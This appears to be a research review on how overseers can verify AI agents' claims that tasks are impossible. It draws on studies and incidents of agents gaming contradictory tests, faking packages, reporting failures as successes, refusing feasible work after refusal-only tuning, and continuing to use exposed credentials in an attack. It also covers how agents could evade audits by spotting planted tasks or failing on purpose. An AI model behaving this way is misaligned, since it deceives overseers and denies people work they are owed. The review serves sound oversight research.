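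When a model in this experiment continues without a tool it needs, the most natural explanation is that it didn't notice the tool was missing, because the researchers ask for a judgement and offer no reward for continuing. But they observe only whether the model continues or stops, so they cannot distinguish a model that noticed nothing from one that noticed the missing tool and went ahead from habit. Several models also gave correct answers without the tools they should have needed, so going ahead was not always a mistake for them. Cheng and colleagues take these answers as a sign that the models had learned the test material in training.

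### Do agents report what they have recognised?

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested what agents do when they can get out of a task by reporting truthfully. They changed the automatic tests for programming problems to contradict the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent could therefore pass the tests only by breaking its instructions.

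On a set of realistic problems with contradictory tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 passed 54 per cent and 49 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the models the option to end the task immediately by asking for human intervention. GPT-5's pass rate fell to 9 per cent and o3's to 12 per cent, while the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

The new option gave the models no information about the tests, and the original instructions had already asked them to look for faults. Failure to notice the faults is therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-5's earlier passes. The option did change what happened after a model reported a fault. Previously, the models had to keep working for a fixed number of turns, with feedback on each failed attempt, even after explaining that something was wrong.

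Instructions had a large effect too. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5 passed 92 per cent of the impossible tasks under a loosely worded prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest one. o3 still passed 33 per cent under the strictest prompt. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

A small study of newer models found similar results. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave agents software to set up that required a package they could not obtain. Without a rule against faking the package, agents faked it in all 16 runs in one comparison. With a rule in the prompt, they still faked it in 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler system built for the study, which combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, two models faked nothing in a total of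 16 runs.

These experiments infer what an agent had recognised from changes in its behaviour, whereas Chen and colleagues score recognition and action separately within the same attempt. They altered solvable tasks to make them impossible to complete. In one task, the agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Some tasks lack something essential from the start, some contain conflicting requirements, and others look normal until the agent discovers the obstacle while working.

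GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks. The researchers' full standard required it to formally abandon the task, give the right reason and invent no result, and it met that standard in only 26. In the other 28 tasks where it identified the obstacle, it failed at least one of these requirements.

This is the clearest case here of a model failing to act on information it had, without any instruction to be strategic. Agents that stopped but skipped the formal step, or recorded the wrong reason, also failed the standard, so the gap is not a count of attempts to deceive. Its size is also uncertain, since it was 44 percentage points in this evaluation but 22 points in a separate one on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues describe the gap without claiming that recognition has any particular causal effect on action.

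They also asked GPT-5.5, in a separate exercise that could not affect its work, how likely each task was to be feasible. It gave a feasible task a higher probability than a blocked one 89 per cent of the time in the command-line tasks and 63 per cent of the time in simulated retail service. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Failure to recognise the obstacle is therefore probably a much larger part of the problem in retail service than in the command-line tasks.

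Obstacles that appeared only during the work were the hardest for the agent to handle. Even after the researchers had improved its instructions and controls, it responded properly to only 44 per cent of these obstacles in command-line tasks and 24 per cent in retail service tasks. These figures include responses that did not give the right reason. The agent responded properly on none of the 11 retail tasks of this kind that the researchers had not used to make these improvements.

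An agent can come to say "I can't" too often when changes to it are selected only for correct refusals. The researchers changed the prompts and software around GPT-5.5 without retraining the model. When they selected changes this way, the agent's success on the blocked command-line tasks used for selection rose from 45 to 94 per cent. In retail service, the same approach brought no improvement on new blocked tasks, and the share of new feasible tasks that the agent solved fell from 59 to 28 per cent. When the researchers also selected for solving feasible tasks, the agent again solved 59 per cent of the new feasible tasks.

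When asked for probabilities, the two retail versions were about equally good at telling feasible tasks from blocked ones, at 86 and 83 per cent. So the difference in how many feasible tasks they solved must have come mostly from something other than their ability to recognise obstacles.

Asking agents to reconsider their decisions helped in retail service but not at the command line. After a single neutral request, agents corrected 58 per cent of their wrong judgements about whether a retail task was feasible and reversed only 2.5 per cent of their right ones. At the command line, which the researchers measured differently, agents corrected none of their failed responses and made 13 per cent of their good ones worse.

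Models have also continued after recognising that an action may not be allowed in cases outside experiments designed to find this behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the patterns that contributed to the incident.

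### Do agents admit that they have failed?

An agent has more evidence about a task after attempting it than before, so its final report should be easier to get right. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) at the company Centific compared agents' final reports with what the agents had achieved. They reran each test's own grading program on the saved output and counted a false claim of completion if the output failed but the agent's last message claimed success.

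The table gives their results for 64 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public test of AI agents. The last figure for Claude Fable 5.1 is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures reported as successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 32 | 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 11 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 16 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 24 | 14 | 58% |

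The newer version in each pair failed less often and was less likely to report a failure as a success. There were so few failures that chance could easily explain every improvement except the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol. The attempts came from a public leaderboard, so different software around the models may account for some of the differences.

Sediqin and colleagues found a similar change on 97 longer professional tasks, this time using the same software for every model. Five models made between 17 (Claude Opus 5) and 55 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) false claims each, while three newer models made between 4 and 13.

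All of these tasks were meant to be solvable, so a false claim of success hides the agent's own failure rather than the difficulty of the task. Sediqin and colleagues point out that such a claim does not show that the agent knew it had failed, since an agent that checks its work badly may sincerely report success. The best hint that an agent did know comes from what they call soft claims, which made up 29 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 55 false claims. In a typical soft claim, the agent reported that its work had passed every check, although the figures it had already recorded fell short of the required standard. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had recognized the failure.

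## How could an overseer of AI systems check claims about difficulty?

An overseer can refute a false claim that nobody could do a task with a single working solution. Showing that a task was unsolvable is much harder, because a failed attempt may only mean that the expert was incompetent. Difficulty checking relies on such demonstrations of unsolvability to expose bluffs.

An overseer of AI systems has some advantages here over the head of an environmental agency. She can run an agent as many times as her budget allows and give it tasks she designed.

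### Planting tasks of known difficulty

The most direct method is to mix in tasks whose difficulty the overseer already knows. The overseer can then catch an agent that claims to have solved an impossible task, or an able agent that says a solvable task can't be done. The main drawback is the work of building and verifying such tasks. Cheng and colleagues' reviewers could not confirm that every altered task in their sample was impossible.

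Research tasks are harder to plant. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute suggest using research completed after an agent's training data ends, or tasks that a specialist can judge but the overseer cannot. Completed research supplies mostly solvable tasks, because few projects prove that a question has no answer.

Planting fails if agents recognise the planted tasks, because they can then be honest on those and bluff on the rest. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the file's purpose to the model under test. They add that models can identify a text's author from subtle clues, so agents may recognise a planted task from details that no human reviewer would think to check.

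### How many checks are enough?

Suppose the overseer learns the difficulty of each task only with probability q, at random, and the expert has almost no stake in her decision. Backus and Little analyse only checks that always happen, but their payoffs also give the answer for random ones. Let

u = p_g(1 − p_e)/(1 − p_g p_e)

be the reputation of an expert who says "I don't know" and escapes the check. If everyone else is honest, an expert who names an answer and escapes the check has a reputation of 1. An incompetent expert is then willing to admit ignorance if

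q(1 − p_e)p_g + (1 − q)u ≥ q p_e + (1 − q),

which means that

q ≥ (1 − u)/[(1 − u) + (1 − p_e)p_g − p_e].

This requires (1 − p_e)p_g to be larger than p_e. If the two are equal, the overseer has to check every task, and if p_e is larger, even that is not enough.

If an agent is competent with probability 0.8 and a fifth of its tasks are solvable, then u is 0.76 and the overseer must check at least 35 per cent of tasks. At that rate, an incompetent agent expects a reputation of 0.72 whether it guesses or admits ignorance. Checking only 23 per cent of tasks would be enough to keep a competent agent honest about an unsolvable task, because any check would expose its bluff.

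The overseer can save effort by checking only the reports that name an answer. An incompetent agent that admits ignorance then runs no risk of exposure, and the overseer needs to check a share (1 − u)/(1 − p_e) of the named answers, or 30 per cent in this example. If everyone is honest, only 16 of every 100 reports name an answer, so she makes about 5 checks per 100 tasks instead of 35.

The overseer could also plant impossible tasks among real ones that she never checks. The planted tasks must then make up a share (1 − u)/(1 − u + p_g) of all tasks. The table compares the three methods, and its solvable share is the share of real tasks that can be solved.

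| Competent share | Solvable share | Random checks, as a share of all reports | Checks on named answers only, as a share of those answers | Planted impossible tasks, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 35% | 30% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 79% | 49% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 74% | 69% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Never enough | Never enough | 56% |

Planted impossible tasks work even in the last row (the running example), because they expose every agent that guesses on them and never count against one that admits ignorance. But the figures assume that agents cannot recognise the planted tasks. If agents recognise half of them, the required share in the second row rises from 23 to 37 per cent, and if they recognise all of them, no share is enough.

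Neither of the simpler methods can expose a false "I can't". This hardly matters in Backus and Little's model, because an expert who knows the answer gains reputation by giving it. An AI agent may have other reasons to decline. The agent in *Agentic Self-Awareness* gave up on many feasible tasks after researchers selected changes to it based only on correct refusals. An overseer worried about this should also plant tasks it knows are solvable.

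### Asking a second expert

If a second expert solves a task that the first called unsolvable, the first was wrong. If the second also fails, that supports the first expert's claim only to the extent that the two could have failed for different reasons.

In the running example, a task still has a 0.25 chance of being solvable after one honest failure. If five experts whose competence is independent all fail, the probability falls to 0.02. But if a hundred copies of one model fail, it stays at 0.25, because the copies are either all competent or all incompetent. Real copies vary between attempts, so repeated attempts can rule out bad luck but not a missing ability.

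Different models probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents may make the same mistakes because they share weights, training processes and data. They describe ten research papers that seem to provide independent evidence that a system is safe but all rest on the same unproven assumption. An overseer who treated such papers, or ten similar agents' reports of failure, as independent would be far too confident.

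The second expert can help without attempting the whole task. Backus and Little suggest asking other experts about the quality of the evidence, for example whether anyone has replicated the studies and whether the subjects were humans or animals. This takes less work than a full attempt, but the overseer then has to trust a second unverified report.

*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) shows when an overseer can keep two experts honest by comparing their reports. In the model, the experts care about the overseer's decision, not their reputations. They choose what to investigate, and in equilibrium both investigate the same thing and learn the same result. If one misreports it, the two reports conflict. The overseer then knows that someone has lied but not who, so she needs a response that leaves either expert worse off than telling the truth would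 have. In the paper's example, honest reports lead her to put the probability of one state at 0.3 or 0.6. If the reports conflict, she acts as if it were 0.4, which both experts like less than her decision after honest reports.

Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response always exists for the investigation the experts like best, but not for every investigation. If the experts' information is unrelated, the overseer learns nothing by comparing their reports.

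This method may not work well with two copies of one model, even when they are given the same evidence. The equilibrium only has to deter an expert from lying when the other tells the truth. Copies with the same training and instructions are likely to lie about the same tasks, and their reports will then agree.

### Paying agents to agree

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) scores agents by how much information their reports share, so the overseer doesn't need correct answers. A language model acts as the evaluator and judges whether two reports are about the same source. The score is the fraction of matching pairs it recognises plus the fraction of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. If the evaluator can only guess, the score is 0.

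To apply the method to difficulty, two competent agents could label the same set of tasks as solvable or unsolvable. Suppose 40 per cent of the tasks are solvable. If both agents are truthful, their labels for the same task always match, while their labels for two different tasks match 52 per cent of the time by chance. An evaluator that accepts every matching pair of labels accepts all the pairs from the same task and rejects 48 per cent of the pairs from different tasks, for a score of 0.48. If one agent calls every task unsolvable, the score is 0.

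The method relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that distorting what an agent knows cannot make its report share more information with another agent's report. A truthful report therefore scores at least as well as any such distortion, whatever the other agent does.

Truthful reports may not be the only ones that score well, though. An agent that swapped the two labels throughout would still score 0.48, because its labels would contain the same information. A few planted tasks would expose the swap. It would be worse if both agents ignored difficulty and called the longer half of the tasks unsolvable. Their labels for the same task would always match, and labels for different tasks would match only half the time, so they would score 0.5 and beat two truthful agents. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover agents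 that add shared but unhelpful content. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such habits.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on content such as summaries and translations, not on reports of difficulty. When they altered responses to mislead the evaluator, the score ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair with one problematic response 70 to 77 per cent of the time. Language models that judged quality directly did so 54 to 67 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The score is useful for comparing agents over many tasks but too unreliable to settle a single claim.

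### Waiting for a stronger system

An overseer can wait to see whether a stronger AI system solves a task that today's agent called unsolvable. This takes little except time, but a later success doesn't always prove the agent wrong, because the stronger system may have abilities or evidence that nobody had when the agent reported.

A later solution can show that a task was solvable, but it cannot show that a task was unsolvable. Suppose that later systems solve half of the solvable tasks, that nobody proves any task unsolvable, and that the overseer doesn't compare answers. As before, agents are competent with probability 0.8 and a fifth of tasks are solvable. Backus and Little do not cover this case, but their payoffs show what happens if the overseer expects honesty.

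| Report | Reputation if someone later solves the task | Reputation if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Names an answer | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.78 |

An agent that names an answer has a reputation of 1 either way, because some honest, informed agents also have tasks that nobody solves again. A bluff is therefore never exposed. An agent that admits ignorance has an average reputation of 0.78 if it is competent and 0.70 if it is not, so every uninformed agent prefers to guess and full honesty fails. The same argument holds if tasks are later solved at any rate below 100 per cent.

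Comparing the agent's answer with any solution found later makes guessing riskier for incompetent agents, but it doesn't restore honesty, because a competent agent with an unsolvable task knows that no solution will ever appear to contradict its answer.

Partial honesty is still possible, because once some agents guess, the overseer becomes suspicious of answers that nobody later confirms. If two answers are equally likely and the overseer does not compare agents' answers, there is an equilibrium in which competent agents are honest and about 82 per cent of incompetent ones admit ignorance. That figure rises to about 99 per cent if later systems solve 99 per cent of the solvable tasks, since a task that stays unsolved is then almost certainly unsolvable. An overseer who can't wait for later systems could include some tasks already known to be impossible.

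### Who makes sure the checks happen?

If checks keep agents honest, they rarely find anything, and whoever carries them out has less reason to continue. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study this problem with two AI agents. A solver gains something from a bad answer, such as a persuasive bluff, but loses reward if an audit catches it. An auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches, pays for every audit, and pays a further penalty if the answer was good. Neither always behaving well nor always cheating is stable for the solver. In the mixed equilibrium,

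share of answers audited = gain from a bad answer / loss if caught,

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

If the solver gains 0.5 from a bad answer and loses 2 when caught, the auditor checks 25 per cent of answers. If the auditor gains 1 from a catch, loses 0.2 on each audit and loses 1 on a false alarm, 40 per cent of answers are good. Doubling the solver's loss to 4 reduces the share of answers audited to 12.5 per cent but leaves the share of good answers at 40 per cent. Tripling the auditor's reward for a catch raises the share of good answers to 70 per cent. This known result about inspections is called the paradox of penalties. Laboratory experiments with people, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, support only part of it. Harsher penalties reduced inspections, but they also deterred offenders more than the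 theory predicts.

The equilibrium may not be stable while both agents are still learning, so Agarwal and colleagues use a controller to adjust the rewards during training. Their solver, a small coding model, either writes a program or abstains. The auditor then either abstains or writes a test that the program should fail if it has a bug. The controller tries eight sets of rewards and favours those that have recently produced the best results, scored on the following scale.

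| Outcome | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, missed | −1.0 |

On this scale, how often the solver should abstain depends on the auditor. If the auditor misses every error and raises no false alarms, an attempt is worth more than abstaining only if its chance of being correct is above 55 per cent. If the auditor catches half of the errors, the threshold falls to 28 per cent.

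With changing rewards, wrong programs fell from 62 to 29 per cent of all the solver's responses to new problems. Under three fixed training schemes, the share stayed at about 60 per cent. In one of them, the auditor had almost stopped auditing, much as the theory predicts can happen. A solver trained alone with a small reward for abstaining did worse in another way, abstaining on 97.5 per cent of problems. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

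They also tested whether the solver's abstentions were justified, by making it attempt every problem. On problems where it would have abstained, 86 per cent of its programs failed, compared with 58 per cent overall. On a harder public test, the figures were 99 and 85 per cent. Most abstentions were therefore justified, although on the first set about one in seven was on a problem the solver could solve.

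An overseer can force an agent to attempt a task it says it can't do. This takes one extra run and a reliable way to grade the result. Success proves the agent's claim was false, but failure doesn't show whether another agent could have done the task. An agent that wanted to hide an ability could also fail on purpose.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a further safeguard that they have not tested. A trusted judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the others, without either agent knowing which. An auditor could no longer hide errors by staying silent. If the judge reviews a tenth of the unflagged answers, each reviewed one counts ten times in estimates of overall quality, so a low review rate makes the estimates unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Cesare Zavattari and others in which random selection could do better than checking the least confident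 reports when agents misjudged their own chances and made correlated errors.

The judge never sees abstentions under this proposal, so it would not catch a false claim that a task is too hard. An overseer could address this by requiring attempts at a random sample of the declined tasks.

### What can a proof certify?

An interactive proof lets a weak verifier check a claim by a powerful prover that she doesn't trust. She asks the prover a series of partly random questions, and is very unlikely to accept a false claim. Most such proofs apply only to computations with a complete mathematical specification. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, extend them to computations that use an outside source, such as human judgement or a database. The verifier then needs to consult that source far less often than she would if she did the computation herself.

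Such a proof can show that an agent carried out a specified procedure correctly. If the procedure covers every possibility, the proof can also show that the task is unsolvable. For example, a complete search of a maze with a blocked junction shows that no route exists. But if an agent proves only that its own method found nothing, the overseer still doesn't know whether a better method would have succeeded.

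When a computation consults an outside source, such as human judges, its result may depend on every single answer, so no interactive proof can work for all such computations. One of Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocols therefore requires the computation to be robust, which means that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. If an agent reports a result based on 1,000 human judgements, and the result can tolerate errors in 5 per cent of them, the agent would have to falsify more than 50 judgements to support a false result. A random sample of 59 judgements would include at least one of the falsified ones about 95 per cent of the time. The full protocol also has to establish that the agent asked the right questions.

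Claims of difficulty often fail this requirement. "Most of these studies find harm" may still hold if a few judgements change, but "none of these 1,000 studies answers the question" becomes false if even one does. An overseer who checked a random sample of 59 of the 1,000 judgements would miss a single falsified one 94 per cent of the time.

Another of their protocols does not need robustness if the outside source has a particular algebraic structure, and the verifier then needs to consult the source only once. Any fixed database can be converted into this form, so an agent could in principle prove that a full search of the database found nothing. The overseer would need reliable access to the converted database, and the proof would cover only what the database records.

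Debate is an alternative in which two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a weaker judge decides between them. It can handle outside sources without these restrictions, but Chen, Kalai and Xi object that it needs two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. A dishonest debater may also produce an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. In a debate about difficulty, the system that calls a task solvable can win by solving it, but its opponent has no equally simple way to win.

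### When nobody can establish the difficulty

The overseer may have to act on some research questions before anyone has checked the answers at all. Bowkis and colleagues discuss plans to have AI agents assess whether the next, more capable system is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents would combine the results of many experiments into one probability. An agent might also report that the evidence cannot support a confident estimate, and the overseer would have to decide whether to believe that.

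The overseer cannot safely settle the question by deploying the system and watching what it does, because a wrong assessment could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed. She also cannot just wait for a stronger system to answer it, because she would first have to know whether that system was trustworthy. In Backus and Little's terms, she has neither answer checking nor difficulty checking, and uninformed experts with only a small stake in the decision never admit ignorance.

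Bowkis and colleagues argue that such assessments could be wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss, so it could also teach agents to report confidence wherever reviewers don't notice that the evidence is too weak.

The overseer could train agents on research questions whose answers she knows and hope that they report as carefully on the others. But she could not measure whether they did without some way to judge their work on those other questions. Dividing a question into smaller ones may help if people can judge the parts more reliably. Some parts will still require difficult judgements, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods do not combine uncertain answers correctly when the errors in those answers are correlated.

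They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, the exercise would show which kinds the second team misses. The same design could test reports of difficulty if the first team instead removed the evidence needed to answer certain questions and the second team had to identify which questions had become unanswerable.
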